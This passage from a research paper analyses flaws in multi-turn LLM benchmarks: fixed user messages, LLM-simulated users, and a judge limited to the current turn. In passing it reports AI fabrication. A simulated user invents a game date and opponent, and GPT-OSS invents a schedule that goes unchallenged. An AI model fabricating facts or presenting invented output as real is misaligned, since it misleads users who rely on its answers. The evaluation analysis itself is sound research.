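SEQUOR and Hy-MultiTurn fix the user's messages in advance, so every model gets the same ones, but a message may not fit what the model has just said. Li and colleagues found the same problem with QuAC's prepared questions. SEQUOR mostly avoids it because its questions don't refer to earlier replies. MultiChallenge also fixes the assistant's earlier replies, so in its self-coherence category a model must stand by advice that usually came from another model.

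ToolTurns avoids misfits by having Qwen3 32B write each message during the conversation, but this introduces other errors. When GPT-4o-mini couldn't find the Lakers' schedule, the simulated user said it had checked the team's website and found a home game against the Sacramento Kings. Neither the date nor the opponent appears in the problem, yet the remaining requests relied on them. The simulated user also can't see the software's output, so it accepted the schedule that GPT-OSS had invented, which a real fan might have noticed.

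Gholami and colleagues added a step in which the same model checks and rewrites each message. The model rewrote 42% of a sample of 1,272 messages. A separate rule-based program detected 335 defects before the rewriting and 197 after it. People compared 120 pairs of messages and preferred the rewritten one in 63.3% of them.

It is hard to measure how realistic a simulated user is. A language model rated the simulated user 0.77 out of 1 for realism and dialogues written by people 0.58. The human dialogues were shorter and involved a different assistant, but because the measure rated people as less realistic than a program, the program's score is weak evidence that it behaves like a person.

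### Errors of the judge

The judge in ToolTurns agreed moderately well with people on whether a request had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.68. Its most relevant weakness is that it is given only the current request's part of the dialogue. In the Ethereum example, Gemma 4 correctly reported the wallet's balances in its first answer. For the follow-up, the software returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge called them fabricated because it didn't have the earlier part of the dialogue. That reason was false, though Gemma's answer may still have been wrong because it ignored the conflict between the two results.

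This error penalises the use of information from an earlier turn, which a multi-turn test should reward, and it can affect only follow-ups. In its explanations, the judge alleged invented or unsupported content in 16.5% of failed follow-ups and 7.3% of failed first requests. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the decline after the first request this error explains.

The judge also treats the software's output as the truth, although another language model fabricates some of it. Opus once correctly converted 11:00 Central Time on 30 September to 9:00 Pacific Time, but the judge marked the answer wrong because the software had ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00.
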